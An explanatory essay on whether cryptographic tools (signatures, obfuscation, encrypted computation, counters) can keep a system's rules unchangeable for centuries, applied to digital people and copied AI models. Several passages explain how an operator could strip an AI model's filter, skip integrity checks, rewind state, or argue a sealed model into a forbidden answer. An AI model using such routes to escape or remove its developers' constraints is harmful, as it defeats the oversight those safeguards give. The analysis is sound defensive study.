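# Can cryptography keep a digital system's rules fixed for centuries against a powerful adversary?

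## What it would mean to fix a system's rules by cryptography

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping data secret, and for showing who produced it and whether anyone has altered it since. Banks, browsers and phones depend on it, mostly for protection that has to last between a few seconds and a few decades. Some writers on the long-run future have considered the far more demanding task of building a digital system whose rules nobody can ever change, so that a right, a ban or a ruler stays in place for centuries. A rule here is a constraint that somebody builds into the system and intends to hold whatever its later operators want. The operator is whoever runs the machine that executes the system. The adversary is anyone, including the operator, who tries to change, remove or avoid the rule.

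In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Holden Karnofsky imagines digital people, meaning computer simulations of particular persons, living together in a virtual environment under a government that turns authoritarian. Its leader, who wants to stay in power forever, gets into the environment's source code (or sends robots to alter the server) and reprograms the environment so that certain things, such as who is in charge, "can never be changed". If such a change is about to happen, the software blocks the action or resets the whole environment to an earlier state. Karnofsky points out that the same method could protect human rights just as permanently.

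He also concedes that someone outside could destroy, hack or otherwise alter the server, but replies that after a long period of space colonisation it might be light-years from anyone who cared to try. However, the dictator in the story installs the rule by editing code or altering hardware, and a rival with the same access could remove it the same way. Digital people can also be copied as easily as any other software, and distance doesn't help with a copy that is already elsewhere.

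In a follow-up later that year, *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and singled out attack from outside as the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. He thought this threat might still fade if one power got far enough ahead of the rest, if the powers divided the galaxy by agreement, or if settlements proved easier to defend than to attack. All three protections are political or military. Robin Hanson, replying to the original essay in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, argued that a society that devotes heavy resources to internal control would lose out to competitors that don't. He added that in a competitive digital world, digital people would do nearly all the work, including building the computers, cooling them and writing their code. If he is right, the people living under a rule would have direct access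 to the machines that enforce it, and distance would do little to protect it. Cryptography is the obvious candidate for protecting a rule from people with that access.

AI models are a nearer case than digital people. A model is a set of files: the weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that runs them, and often a separate filter that blocks certain requests. If someone copies these files to a machine that the developer doesn't control, could anything in them make the developer's constraints hold there? An attacker can also build a similar model without the files, and no lock on the originals could constrain it. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026) describes extraction attacks, in which an attacker queries a model repeatedly and reconstructs a similar one from the answers, and lists the safeguards against misuse among the things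 at risk.

### Three different demands

Someone who asks for an unchangeable rule may want any of three things. The weakest is detection, which means that others can tell if anyone changes the rule. A stronger demand is refusal, which means that the system will not run unless the rule is present and intact. The strongest is that no unprotected copy exists, which means that every usable copy of the system contains both the rule and the check that enforces it. Standard cryptographic tools mostly provide detection, though it is easy to assume they provide more.

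A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) explains that even a slight change to the file gives a very different hash, and that finding a second file with the same hash is impractically difficult. WikiLeaks has posted hashes of sensitive documents on Twitter before releasing the documents. In at least one case the released files did not match the hashes, so readers could tell that someone had modified the files in between. A record-keeper can protect a whole history similarly by putting the hash of the previous block's header into each new block of records. The keeper can still remove an old entry, but can't hide the removal from anyone who remembers the latest header. Garfinkel calls such a log tamper-evident.

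A digital signature also lets people check who signed a file. The signer feeds a secret key and the file, or usually the file's hash, into a signing algorithm, which produces a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the code came from the secret key and that file. In *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Barker and Barker (2025) use "provides data integrity" to mean that people can use an algorithm to detect unauthorised modifications.

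Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It comes closest to the demand that no unprotected copy exist, since a thief who takes only the scrambled file has nothing usable. Ordinarily, though, a machine has to decrypt a program before running it, and at that moment whoever controls the machine can copy the readable version. (Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it, is an exception with problems of its own.)

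None of these tools can reject anything by itself. A hash comparison or signature check only returns a pass or a fail, and software then has to reject whatever fails.

### Keys, and how much work it takes to break them

The oldest encryption schemes are symmetric, meaning that the same secret key scrambles and unscrambles a message. In Garfinkel's example, the key is the number 1 and the method moves each letter forward by that many places, so HELLO becomes IFMMP. Modern symmetric ciphers are much stronger, but both parties still need the same secret key, which is awkward. Public-key methods, which date from the 1970s, give each party a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other secret, and nobody should be able to work out the secret key from the public one.

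A symmetric method can also protect a rule file against alteration, using a message authentication code, but the same key both makes the code and checks it. A machine that can check the file therefore holds the key its operator would need to forge a code for altered rules. With a signature, the machine holds only the public key, which can't be used to forge a signature.

Cryptographers measure security in bits. NIST's glossary entry *security strength* defines a system with S bits of security as one that takes roughly 2^S basic operations to break, so each extra bit doubles the work. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second could try every 80-bit key in two weeks, but it would need about eleven trillion years to try all 3.4 × 10^38 128-bit keys. If attackers' machines doubled in speed every two years for a century (nobody knows whether hardware could keep that up), every key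 would lose 50 bits of effective strength. This would reduce a 128-bit key to 78 bits, which is breakable, and a 256-bit key to 206 bits, which is still far out of reach.

A key's length in bits can differ widely from the bits of security it provides. Barker and Barker rate a 3,072-bit key for RSA, a common public-key scheme, at 128 bits of security, because mathematicians know much faster ways to attack RSA than trying every key. An n-bit security rating is thus based on the best known attack, and it can fall if researchers find a faster one.

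Security of this kind is computational, meaning that it holds only while some mathematical problem takes too much computation to solve. Information-theoretic security holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. The standard example is the one-time pad. The sender writes the message as bits, say 1011, and takes a random secret key of the same length, say 0110. The sender then writes 0 wherever the two agree and 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. Someone who sees only 1101 can't learn which four-bit message was sent, because each possible message corresponds to exactly one key, and all the keys were equally likely. Claude Shannon worked out the theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a textbook chapter on that work, states that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. The sender also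 can't safely use the key twice.

A one-time pad can't keep a rule fixed, because it protects secrecy but does nothing against alteration. An adversary who flips the first bit of the ciphertext 1101 also flips the first bit of the decrypted message, without knowing the key. If that bit stood for "forbidden", it now stands for "allowed". Signatures do address alteration, but they can't have information-theoretic security, because the checking method is public and an adversary with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one passed. A rule that rests on a publicly checkable signature therefore rests on a computational assumption, however long the key.

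### A signed rule file

Suppose a developer ships a program that controls some machinery, along with a file of rules and a signature on that file. The developer keeps the secret key, and the public key sits inside the program. Before each action the program goes through these steps:

1. It reads the rule file and computes its hash.
2. It uses the built-in public key to check the signature against that hash.
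3. If the check fails, it stops.
4. If the check succeeds, it compares the proposed action with the rules and goes ahead only if they allow it.

Cryptography protects the rules against an outsider who can intercept the rule file on its way to the machine but can't tamper with the program. To get a laxer file accepted, the outsider needs a valid signature on it, and forging one takes about 2^128 steps at 128-bit security. Finding a laxer file with the same hash as the real one is also infeasible. If the developer once signed a laxer version, the outsider could send that one again, but careful designs prevent this by checking version numbers.

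The operator, who owns the machine, can get around the rules without breaking a key. They can open the program, find the instruction for step 3 and change "stop" to "continue". They can replace the built-in public key with a new one and sign whatever rules they like; Barker and Barker warn that substituting a key throws doubt on everything the key protects. They can also cut out the part of the program that drives the machinery and run it without the rest. If the developer moves from 128 to 256 bits, the outsider's task grows by a factor of 2^128, but the operator's edit takes no longer than before.

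The developer might respond by signing the program as well. Something then has to check that signature, perhaps the operating system, but the operator can edit that too. Each further layer of checking has the same problem unless it is something the operator can't edit. One candidate is trusted hardware, a chip built to protect its keys and computation from its owner. Another is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that people can run it but can't read or usefully alter its inner workings.

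Computer security usually assumes that attackers are trying to gain the operator's control over a machine, but an adversary who owns the machine already has it. The Stanford review observes that attackers can often get around even perfect cryptography through flaws in the computer that runs it. Garfinkel's list of ways to get around message encryption includes stealing the recipient's private key, fooling the sender about whose key is whose, and planting malware on either device.

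The copied AI model fits the same pattern. Its files can carry a signature, which lets anyone who wants the original, such as a hospital, confirm that they have the weights the developer released. A new operator who wants to remove the filter can skip the check. If the constraint is in the weights themselves, there is no single instruction to delete, and it takes experiments to find out how much work removing the constraint requires. A signature would let other people detect the altered weights, but it wouldn't make the weights any harder to alter.

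The developer's secret update key is another weak point. Its signature authorises changes to the rules, so anyone who obtains the key can change them without breaking the cryptography. A developer who wanted permanence could destroy the key. Barker and Barker note that this means destroying every copy, including backups and printouts, which is hard to prove to anyone else. Destroying the key also leaves nobody able to issue a replacement signature under that authority when the original method starts to weaken.

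### What the adversary can do

A rule that has to last centuries must be designed to withstand an adversary who has the machine itself, ample time, quantum computers, and AI that finds new attacks.

Encrypted secrets are harder to protect over time than signed files. An adversary can save an encrypted file today and wait for a method of breaking it, and Barker and Barker warn that re-encrypting the original later may come too late. A signed file can still be trusted after its signature method fails if someone applies a stronger signature, or protects the file in some other way, before then. Over a few centuries, someone would have to do this more than once.

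Quantum computers threaten public-key methods in particular. Barker and Barker state that future quantum computers running known algorithms are projected to defeat RSA and elliptic-curve signature schemes. A key with 128 bits of security against ordinary computers could then be easy to break. In their draft, they therefore question whether a single number should describe security strength, and they grade newer schemes by comparison with the resources needed to attack a reference cipher or hash function, using either ordinary or quantum computers. The older public-key schemes fall below the lowest grade. The schemes meant to replace them, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist quantum attack.

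AI could help an adversary in two ways. The Stanford review notes that language models can find vulnerabilities in software, which helps both defenders and attackers. Such a flaw can put an outsider in the operator's position. An AI might also find a better mathematical attack on a signature scheme. That would lower the scheme's n without any new hardware, and nobody can now calculate how much computation an undiscovered attack would need.

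Possession means that the adversary can read the disk and memory, stop the machine, alter its programs and copy everything on it. The adversary can also rewind a program, which means restoring a saved earlier state and running it again with other inputs. The reset mechanism in Karnofsky's environment is a kind of rewinding, and whoever owns the server can use it too. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Paul Christiano considers an adversary of roughly this strength. He asks how a digital person could keep control of their surroundings, and avoid unauthorised rewinding or duplication, while an adversary has their source code. He thinks that one could modify the code to keep the person in control of their surroundings. The computational overhead would be very high with current cryptography. It might eventually become manageable for some digital people, though probably never for most.

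## Theorems on programs that run but cannot be altered

The operator in the signed-rule example got past the check by opening the program and changing one instruction. Obfuscation would remove that option. An operator who owned the machine and held every file would still get only the answers the program's rule allows. This protection would rest on mathematics alone rather than on a special chip or a trusted company, so it is the strongest candidate for protecting a program on a machine the adversary owns.

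### The ideal, and why no method reaches it for every program

Ideally, having an obfuscated program would be like having the program in a sealed box with a keyboard and a screen. You could type in inputs and read the outputs, and having the code would tell you nothing more. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, define this ideal formally and prove that no method achieves it for all programs. (They first published the result in 2001.) In their definition, an obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that meets three conditions:

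- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P.
- For every efficient attacker A with the code O(P), there is an efficient simulator S with only the sealed box, and the probability that A outputs 1 differs from the probability that S outputs 1 by a negligible amount.

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as the program's size n grows. Cryptographers call the last condition the virtual black box property. It covers only attackers trying to answer a yes-or-no question about P. Barak and colleagues chose this weak version because proving it impossible also rules out the stronger versions.

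The proof starts with two small programs. Pick two random secret strings, α and β, each k bits long.

- Program C outputs β if its input is α. On any other input it outputs k zeros.
- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone with the code of both programs can feed C to D, and D will output 1. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled them, because scrambling doesn't change what they compute. If C is replaced with a program Z that outputs zeros on every input, D will output 0 unless β happens to be all zeros, which has a 1 in 2^k chance. Someone with the code can therefore almost always tell C from Z.

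Someone with only the sealed boxes can't tell C from Z. They would have to type in α to see any difference, and each guess has a 1 in 2^k chance of being right. They can't feed C to D, because they don't have C's code. They could feed D a program of their own, but D would output 0 unless that program happened to output β on α, and they know neither string. The scrambled code therefore reveals a fact that the boxes keep hidden.

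To get the same result for a single program, Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a program F with one extra input bit. F behaves like C if the bit is 0 and like D if it is 1. An attacker with the code of F fixes the bit at 0 in one copy and at 1 in another, then runs the second copy with the first as its input.

Much of the theory deals with circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates that accept inputs of one fixed length, and an obfuscated circuit may be too big to fit into its own input. Barak and colleagues solve this problem with a modified D that lets an attacker test circuits larger than D's input. The modification requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but anyone who had an efficient obfuscator could use it to build a one-way function. So no efficient obfuscator of this kind exists, whether or not one-way functions do.

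They also prove the stronger result that, for some programs, an attacker can reconstruct the entire source code from any program that computes the same function, in time roughly quadratic in that program's running time. Someone who can only choose inputs and see the outputs can't tell one particular bit of the source from a coin flip. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time couldn't protect these programs.

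### What the counterexample leaves open

The proof relies on programs that reveal something when run on their own code, a counterexample Barak and colleagues call "somewhat contrived". It means that no general tool can provide the ideal guarantee for every program, but not that anyone can reverse-engineer a given obfuscated program, such as an AI model with a filter. Barak and colleagues leave open whether an obfuscator could provide that guarantee for a narrower class that still includes useful programs.

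Limiting the tool to simple programs doesn't help much. If factoring large numbers is hard, as most cryptographers believe, similar counterexamples exist even among very shallow circuits, and any class that excludes them is too simple for much of cryptography. Barak and colleagues also constructed signature schemes that meet the standard definition of security but let anyone with a program that signs under the secret key compute the key from it. A design that hides a signing key inside an obfuscated program therefore can't rely on that definition alone to keep the key secret.

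Even a perfect sealed box would not stop someone who can work out a program's whole behaviour by asking it questions. They could write a new program that behaves the same way and change the rule in it. A program that only compares a temperature with a limit offers no resistance to this. A sealed AI model would offer more, and its answers would not include anything the rule had blocked.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

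Barak and colleagues suggested two weaker definitions that their proof doesn't rule out. One of them, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), has since become the main target of research. Suppose one program computes (x + 1)², another computes x² + 2x + 1, and both are padded to the same size. Because they give the same answer for every x, an iO scheme must be able to scramble either one without anyone being able to tell which it was.

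Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, define it formally. The obfuscated circuit must agree with the original on every input. In addition, let C₀ and C₁ be any two circuits with the same size, input length and output length, and with C₀(x) = C₁(x) for every x. The scheme is (T, γ)-secure if, for every attacker A whose running time is at most about T,

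Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] and Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1] differ by at most γ.

T and γ depend on a security parameter λ, which the designer raises to increase security. In the strong version that Jain and colleagues aim for, T is 2^(λ^c) for some positive constant c, and γ is 1/T.

This definition does not mention secrets or tampering. An impractically slow obfuscator could satisfy it by searching through all programs in a fixed order and printing the first one that behaves like the original. It would turn any two programs with the same behaviour into the same program, but that program might be readable.

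Obfuscation that meets this definition can still protect a rule, though the argument is indirect. Suppose C₀ is an AI model that drafts an answer to every question and then blanks out the drafts its rule forbids. Suppose there is also a circuit C₁, with the same size and behaviour, from which nobody could extract a forbidden answer. Anyone who could extract recognisable forbidden answers from iO(C₀) could then distinguish it from iO(C₁), which the definition rules out. The argument requires only that C₁ exists, not that anyone knows how to write it. Proving that such a circuit exists for a real AI model would be very hard, and if forbidden answers can be extracted from every equivalent circuit of that size, iO provides no protection.

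### An iO scheme built on four assumptions

Before 2020, every known iO construction depended on a hardness assumption that its designers invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of these. Jain and colleagues proved that iO exists if four older assumptions hold in a strong form. Under each assumption, no efficient attacker can tell certain structured data from random data.

- SXDH concerns numbers hidden as exponents. Given g^x and g^y, an attacker can't tell g^(xy) from g^z for a random z. The assumption applies to two groups at once, which a function called a pairing connects. Cryptographers first defined it in 2005.
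- Learning with errors (LWE), also from 2005, concerns linear equations in a secret s where every equation carries a small random error. The results look random to anyone who doesn't know s.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN), here over large fields, also concerns noisy linear equations. Most of them are exactly right, but a few are off by arbitrary amounts. Its origins go back to coding theory in the 1950s.
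- The fourth is that a very simple pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) random-looking bits, for some positive constant τ, and each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Oded Goldreich proposed such generators about twenty years before this result.

The construction uses functional encryption, in which the holder of a special key learns one chosen function of an encrypted message and nothing else about it. In outline, the obfuscator encrypts the program, and the user runs it by supplying the input one bit at a time. Each step produces a new ciphertext containing the program and the input so far. The last step reveals only the output.

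The hard part was building strong enough functional encryption from a pairing. A pairing multiplies two hidden numbers, producing g_T^(ab) from g₁^a and g₂^b without revealing a or b. It can do this only once, because the result is in a third group where the pairing no longer applies. Jain and colleagues therefore needed a pseudorandom generator whose output can be computed with a single round of multiplying secret values together, which is fewer rounds than an ordinary generator G needs.

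The solution is to publish b = sA + e + σ, a disguised version of G's secret seed σ. Here A is public, s is secret, and e is the LPN error, which is zero in most positions. Wherever e is zero, b − sA equals the true seed bit, so the scheme can compute G from b and s instead of from σ. The few nonzero errors corrupt only a few output bits, and a short secret list of corrections, prepared in advance, repairs them. Computing certain products of the entries of s in advance reduces the remaining work to one round of multiplication.

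The theorem is conditional on four assumptions. An attacker who breaks the scheme, as designed and with suitable parameters, must also have broken at least one of them. Later work needs only three assumptions but still relies on the pairing.

### Attacks on the quantum-resistant candidates

The weak point is the pairings, which in practice come from elliptic curves. Anyone who can recover x from g^x can compute g^(xy) and compare, so SXDH fails. A large quantum computer could recover x quickly with Shor's algorithm. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that one of their assumptions can be broken in quantum polynomial time. This is close to disqualifying for protection meant to last centuries, because nobody can upgrade a copy that an adversary has already saved.

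Researchers have therefore been trying to build iO from lattice problems such as LWE, which has no known fast quantum attack. Most of these schemes encrypt the program homomorphically, so that the user can compute an encrypted table of its outputs. The user then needs extra information, called a hint, that decrypts the outputs and nothing else. The security of these schemes depends on a new assumption that the hint doesn't leak too much.

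Assumptions of this kind have often failed. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) lists four earlier ones, behind iO or a weaker relative of it. Researchers have found an outright attack on one and counterexamples to the other three, meaning particular ways of filling in the details that someone can break. One of those counterexamples, against "private-coin evasive LWE", is the paper's own. *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE* (2025) gives another attack on an assumption in that family. Other iO candidates, including one called local mixing, face no known quantum attack, but nobody has reduced their security to a simple problem that others could study.

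Hsieh and colleagues propose a replacement called CRO. Its hint is the randomness behind certain encryptions of zero, and they prove that this hint looks random on its own. The hint also reveals nothing obvious about the errors in the LWE equations, which several earlier attacks exploited. They conclude that the known attacks don't apply directly. CRO has had little more than a year of public scrutiny, and its predecessors also looked plausible to their designers. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) propose another lattice candidate, with its own assumptions, in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*.

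Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, still describe the existence of quantum-resistant iO as the main pressing question in the field. Their paper, revised in May 2026, shows that if a strong form of LWE holds, anyone who can obfuscate pseudorandom functions (keyed functions whose outputs look random) in a particular average-case sense can obfuscate every program. This gives cryptographers a narrower problem to solve, but nobody has yet solved it using LWE alone.

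Working code is a separate problem from the theory. *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* is a first-person account of cracking an implemented candidate, by someone who started out knowing nothing about iO.

### Christiano's controller

A sound iO scheme, if somebody eventually builds one, would apply to circuits, which take one input and give one output, but an AI or a digital person runs for a long time and remembers what has happened. Christiano's *Secure homes for digital people* contains a design that extends iO to any program with a memory, although he had digital people in mind.

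Let C be a circuit that takes the current state S[t] and an input, and produces the next state S[t+1] and an output. Christiano wraps C in a controller C′ with a secret key inside it, obfuscates C′, and hands that out together with an encrypted and signed starting state. At each step the operator gives C′ an encrypted state and a new input, and C′ does the following:

1. It checks that its own key signed the encrypted state, and otherwise goes no further.
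2. It decrypts the state.
3. It applies C to the state and the input.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state.
5. It returns the new encrypted state and the output.

Suppose C is an AI model whose state includes the conversation so far and an entry that reads "toxin recipes: refuse". The operator wants a recipe. They could try flipping bits in the encrypted state to turn "refuse" into "answer", a kind of change that a one-time pad can't prevent, but the altered state would fail the signature check in step 1. They could write a new state with a laxer entry, but they would need the secret key to sign it, and the only copy is inside the controller.

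The operator could also try to skip the check, which worked in the signed-rule example. Here the check, the key and the AI model are all inside C′, which the operator has only in obfuscated form, so they can't find the check to cut it out. They also can't run the model without the controller, because they have no readable copy of the model and no readable state to give it.

If everything works, the operator can use the code only as part of a valid execution history. Such a history begins with the original state, and each later state results from applying C to the previous state and some input. The operator can still run many copies, return to an older state or switch the system off. But the rule "toxin recipes: refuse" stays in force in every valid history unless C itself contains a way to change it.

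Christiano doesn't prove this. He leaves the analysis as "an easy exercise for the reader" and jokes that these are famous last words in cryptography. The exercise takes some care, because iO doesn't directly guarantee that a key inside a program stays hidden. The controller is a program that signs, and Barak and colleagues showed that for some signature schemes, anyone who has such a program can recover the key. A designer would have to choose a suitable scheme and prove that it works with iO. The usual proof shows that the program looks the same as an equivalent one that lacks the critical part of the key.

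### A cheaper version with encrypted computation and proofs

Christiano estimated that iO slows a program down by a factor closer to 10 billion than to 10. At a factor of 10 billion, a one-second computation would take about 317 years. He doubts that further research will make iO efficient enough to obfuscate a whole digital person, so he suggests obfuscating only a small controller and doing most of the computation by other means.

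One of those is fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). It lets a machine take encryptions of 3 and 5 and produce an encryption of 8 without seeing any of the three numbers. By combining many such operations, the machine can run a whole program on encrypted data. In 2001 nobody knew whether this was possible. Barak and colleagues pointed out that obfuscation would make it possible, because one could publish an obfuscated program that decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result. Christiano's controller follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Cryptographers have since found ways to build FHE without obfuscation.

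FHE can't enforce a rule by itself. The answer comes out encrypted, so somebody needs a key to read it, and an operator with that key could decrypt everything else too. The operator can also run a different program on the encrypted data, such as one that ignores the rule. The controller therefore needs evidence that the operator ran the right program.

Proofs of correct computation provide that evidence. The operator's machine runs the program and attaches a short proof, which anyone can check with much less work than repeating the computation. gubsheep, in *Programmable Cryptography (Part 1)*, describes a widely used kind called zkSNARKs, which prove that someone ran a given piece of code correctly on secret inputs without revealing those inputs. In the AI example, the cheaper version works like this:

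1. The operator's machine takes the encrypted state and the new question, and runs the model under FHE.
2. It produces an encrypted answer, an encrypted new state, and a proof that it ran exactly the specified model with its rule.
3. The obfuscated controller checks the proof and the signature on the old state.
4. If both are valid, the controller decrypts the answer, and only the answer, and signs the new state.

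An operator who ran the model without its rule would have no valid proof, and the controller wouldn't decrypt the result.

Christiano guesses that FHE might eventually require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as running a program normally, and that proofs might come closer to doubling the computation than to multiplying it by 100. A simulated brain might need less than full FHE, because its owner only has to hide the brain's state, not the fact that the machine is simulating a brain. Christiano would not be surprised if the total slowdown fell to a factor of 2, but he also finds a factor of 10 or 10,000 quite plausible. These are his guesses, and nobody has combined these techniques at this scale.

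### What the seal would not protect against

The controller guarantees that C runs as written, so any mistake in C is sealed in too. An adversary can try trillions of inputs to find one that makes the program do something its designer never intended, such as printing its own code. Christiano thinks that with today's software engineering this would be fatal unless the protected software were extremely simple. He expects that in the long run, writing secure software will be easier than making the cryptography fast enough. Formally checking C before sealing it could help, but no one can fix a flaw found afterwards if the program is unchangeable.

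A protected mind can also be persuaded. An adversary might talk a digital person into revealing their own source code. Christiano suggests that the person could guard against this by giving up the ability to inspect the code, but he thinks enough persuasion might still work, especially if the adversary can return to a saved state and try again. Someone could likewise argue a sealed AI model into giving a forbidden answer. Every signature is valid and every step follows the program, so the controller detects no violation. A separate filter inside the seal would still check the answer, but no more reliably than it did before sealing.

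The design also depends on what happened before sealing, because a single surviving unprotected copy is enough to get around the rule. Christiano's instructions are to distribute the protected version and "hopefully destroy any unprotected copies". A digital person's scan exists in readable form before anyone obfuscates it, and so do an AI model's weights, probably on many machines and in backups. Whoever did the sealing also had access to the secret key and could have kept a copy. Theorems about obfuscation can't establish that no unprotected copy survives.

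### Does the cost rule it out for powerful AI?

The published figures for the computational overhead of obfuscation itself are mostly estimates, and they are enormous. The Ethereum Foundation's *Privacy on the Blockchain* (2016) described a billion-fold overhead as normal and often optimistic. It cited an estimate that multiplying two 2-bit numbers in obfuscated form would take 1.3 × 10^8 years. An ordinary processor multiplies them unobfuscated in about a nanosecond, so the slowdown would be around 10^24.

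Obfuscation was still far too slow ten years later. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports on a June 2026 essay by Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who called the running times "literally galactic" and said that cautious security settings lead to expected times longer than the lifetime of the universe. Even a job that normally takes a full second would be slowed by a factor of more than 10^17 if it ran for the universe's present age, so Christiano's 10^10 looks optimistic for the schemes with the best security arguments.

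*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) speeds up one step of a lattice scheme, the conversion of functional encryption into iO. Earlier designs did this by running the encryption algorithm inside itself once for every input bit. *Diamond iO* uses matrix products instead. It estimates, from calculations rather than timed runs, that the step becomes at least 2^118 times faster and takes less than 10^-31 per cent of the total running time. Nearly all of the running time would then go to the functional encryption that remains. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of an Ethereum research project working on practical iO, lists obfuscation of 64 bits or more as a goal for 2026 and puts its own completion at 10%.

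The argument that overhead rules the method out for powerful AI would hold even at far less extreme figures. Developers already spend heavily on computing power to train and run their best models. If sealing made a model 10,000 times slower, machines that could run 10,000 unsealed copies could run only one sealed copy. Faster chips wouldn't close the gap, because they would speed up unsealed models just as much. As in Hanson's point about competition, a developer or government that accepted the slowdown would fall behind those that refused it, so the systems whose rules matter most would go unsealed.

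The usual reply is that cryptographic overheads can fall very quickly. In a comment on Schneier's 2020 blog post *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, the cryptographer Chris Peikert noted that FHE had improved by many orders of magnitude in the decade since researchers first showed it was possible, and he thought something similar would probably happen with obfuscation. Buterin compares obfuscation today with zkSNARKs around 2010, and suggests that researchers and AI tools could now reduce the overhead step by step. The survey *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* gives a more cautious forecast, that deployment at scale could take years or even decades. Even decades would be short compared with centuries. No theorem says that obfuscation has to be this slow, and in the hybrid that needs less computation, only the controller would have to be obfuscated.

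The argument from computational overhead is convincing for AI systems in the near future. It is much weaker over centuries, and weaker still if a single power has no serious competitors and can tolerate running its most important system slowly. A bigger problem for permanence is that no scheme yet combines the advances in efficiency with those in security. Quantum computers could break the otherwise well-founded schemes of Jain and colleagues. Diamond iO avoids pairings, but it relies on a new assumption of its own and on a version of private-coin evasive LWE, a family of assumptions in which researchers found counterexamples in 2025.

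## Theorems on preventing copies and replays

Christiano's controller, if it worked, would restrict an operator to valid execution histories but would not limit how many the operator ran. This matters little for a rule such as "Toxin recipes: refuse", which applies to every question in every history. Other rules, such as "at most three attempts" or "never after this date", depend on what has already happened. An operator who can copy and restore the program can defeat these rules without altering it.

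### Why a program can't tell that someone has rewound it

An ordinary (classical) program's next step depends only on its memory and inputs. The operator can copy the memory, let the program run, and later restore the copy. The program then has no trace of what happened in between, because restoring the copy overwrites any record it made. Obfuscation and encryption don't prevent this, since the operator can copy the memory without being able to read it. Christiano accepts in *Secure homes for digital people* that on classical computers nothing can stop an attacker from running many valid histories.

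Suppose a sealed controller releases a document to anyone who enters the right four-digit code, but locks permanently after three wrong guesses. Its encrypted and signed state contains the entry "attempts left: 3". The operator saves this state and tries 0000, 0001 and 0002, and the controller locks. The operator then restores the saved state, which still allows three attempts, and tries the next three codes. The controller accepts the restored state because its signature is valid. By repeating this, the operator finds the code after at most 3,334 rounds.

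A date limit fails in much the same way. The program has no clock of its own, so it must take the date as an input. Even if it accepts only dates signed by a trusted time service, the operator can save its state just after it accepts a genuine date in 2030, then resume from that state in 2040 with a new question. The designer could prevent this by requiring the time service to sign each question together with the current date, but then every new input would have to be sent to an outside party whom everyone trusts, for as long as the rule is supposed to last.

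### A counter outside the program

Christiano's first repair replaces the outside party with a small piece of trusted hardware. It needs very little computing power, because all it does is sign and count:

1. The device holds a secret key and a counter k, which starts at 0.
2. When the operator submits an input x, the device signs the pair (x, k) and adds 1 to the counter.
3. The controller keeps track of its own step number, and it accepts an input only if the device has signed it with that number.

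After three wrong guesses, the device's counter is at 3. If the operator restores the original state, the controller requires an input signed with the number 0, and the device will never sign another input with that number. The operator can resubmit the old signed guess, 0000, but will only get the old answer. A second device doesn't help either, because the controller checks signatures against the first device's public key. A digital person who wanted to be copied could authorise it by giving the copy another device's public key. To enforce a date limit, the device would also need a clock that the operator can't reset.

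The guarantee depends on the device keeping its key secret and its counter moving forward. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any input with any number, and owners of real devices have had some success with such attacks.

### Devices that reveal one secret out of two

Christiano's second design uses simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. A trusted manufacturer gives device number n a signature on (n, 0) and a signature on (n, 1). At every step the controller has a list of 100 such devices, and the operator moves it forward like this:

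1. The operator submits an input, along with the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the following step.
2. The controller hashes all of this into a string of 100 bits and outputs the string.
3. For each position in the string, the operator asks the matching device for its 0-secret or its 1-secret, as the bit requires.
4. The controller checks the 100 signatures and only then processes the input.

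Suppose there are four devices instead of 100, and the guess 1234 hashes to 0110 while the guess 5678 hashes to 0011. The first guess requires the 1-secret from device 2 and the 0-secret from device 4. The second requires the 0-secret from device 2 and the 1-secret from device 4, which an operator who has already used the devices for 1234 can't get. In general, two different inputs give strings that differ in at least one position, unless their hashes happen to match. To use both inputs, the operator would need the device at that position to release both of its secrets. Because the hash also covers the new serial numbers, the operator can't split the history by naming two different sets of devices for the next step.

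One hundred devices are too few against a determined adversary. Finding two inputs with the same 100-bit hash takes only about 2^50 attempts, or 13 days at a billion attempts per second. The operator could then run both inputs. With 256 devices, the search would take about 2^128 attempts. The scheme also uses up a fresh set of devices at every step, so a program that takes a million steps would need 256 million devices.

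### One-time programs

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) had already studied this device, which they called a one-time memory, in *One-Time Programs*. They used it to turn any program into one that its holder can run only once, on an input of their choice. The device holds two keys and a bit that records whether anyone has used it. When a user requests one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, sets it to 1 and releases that key.

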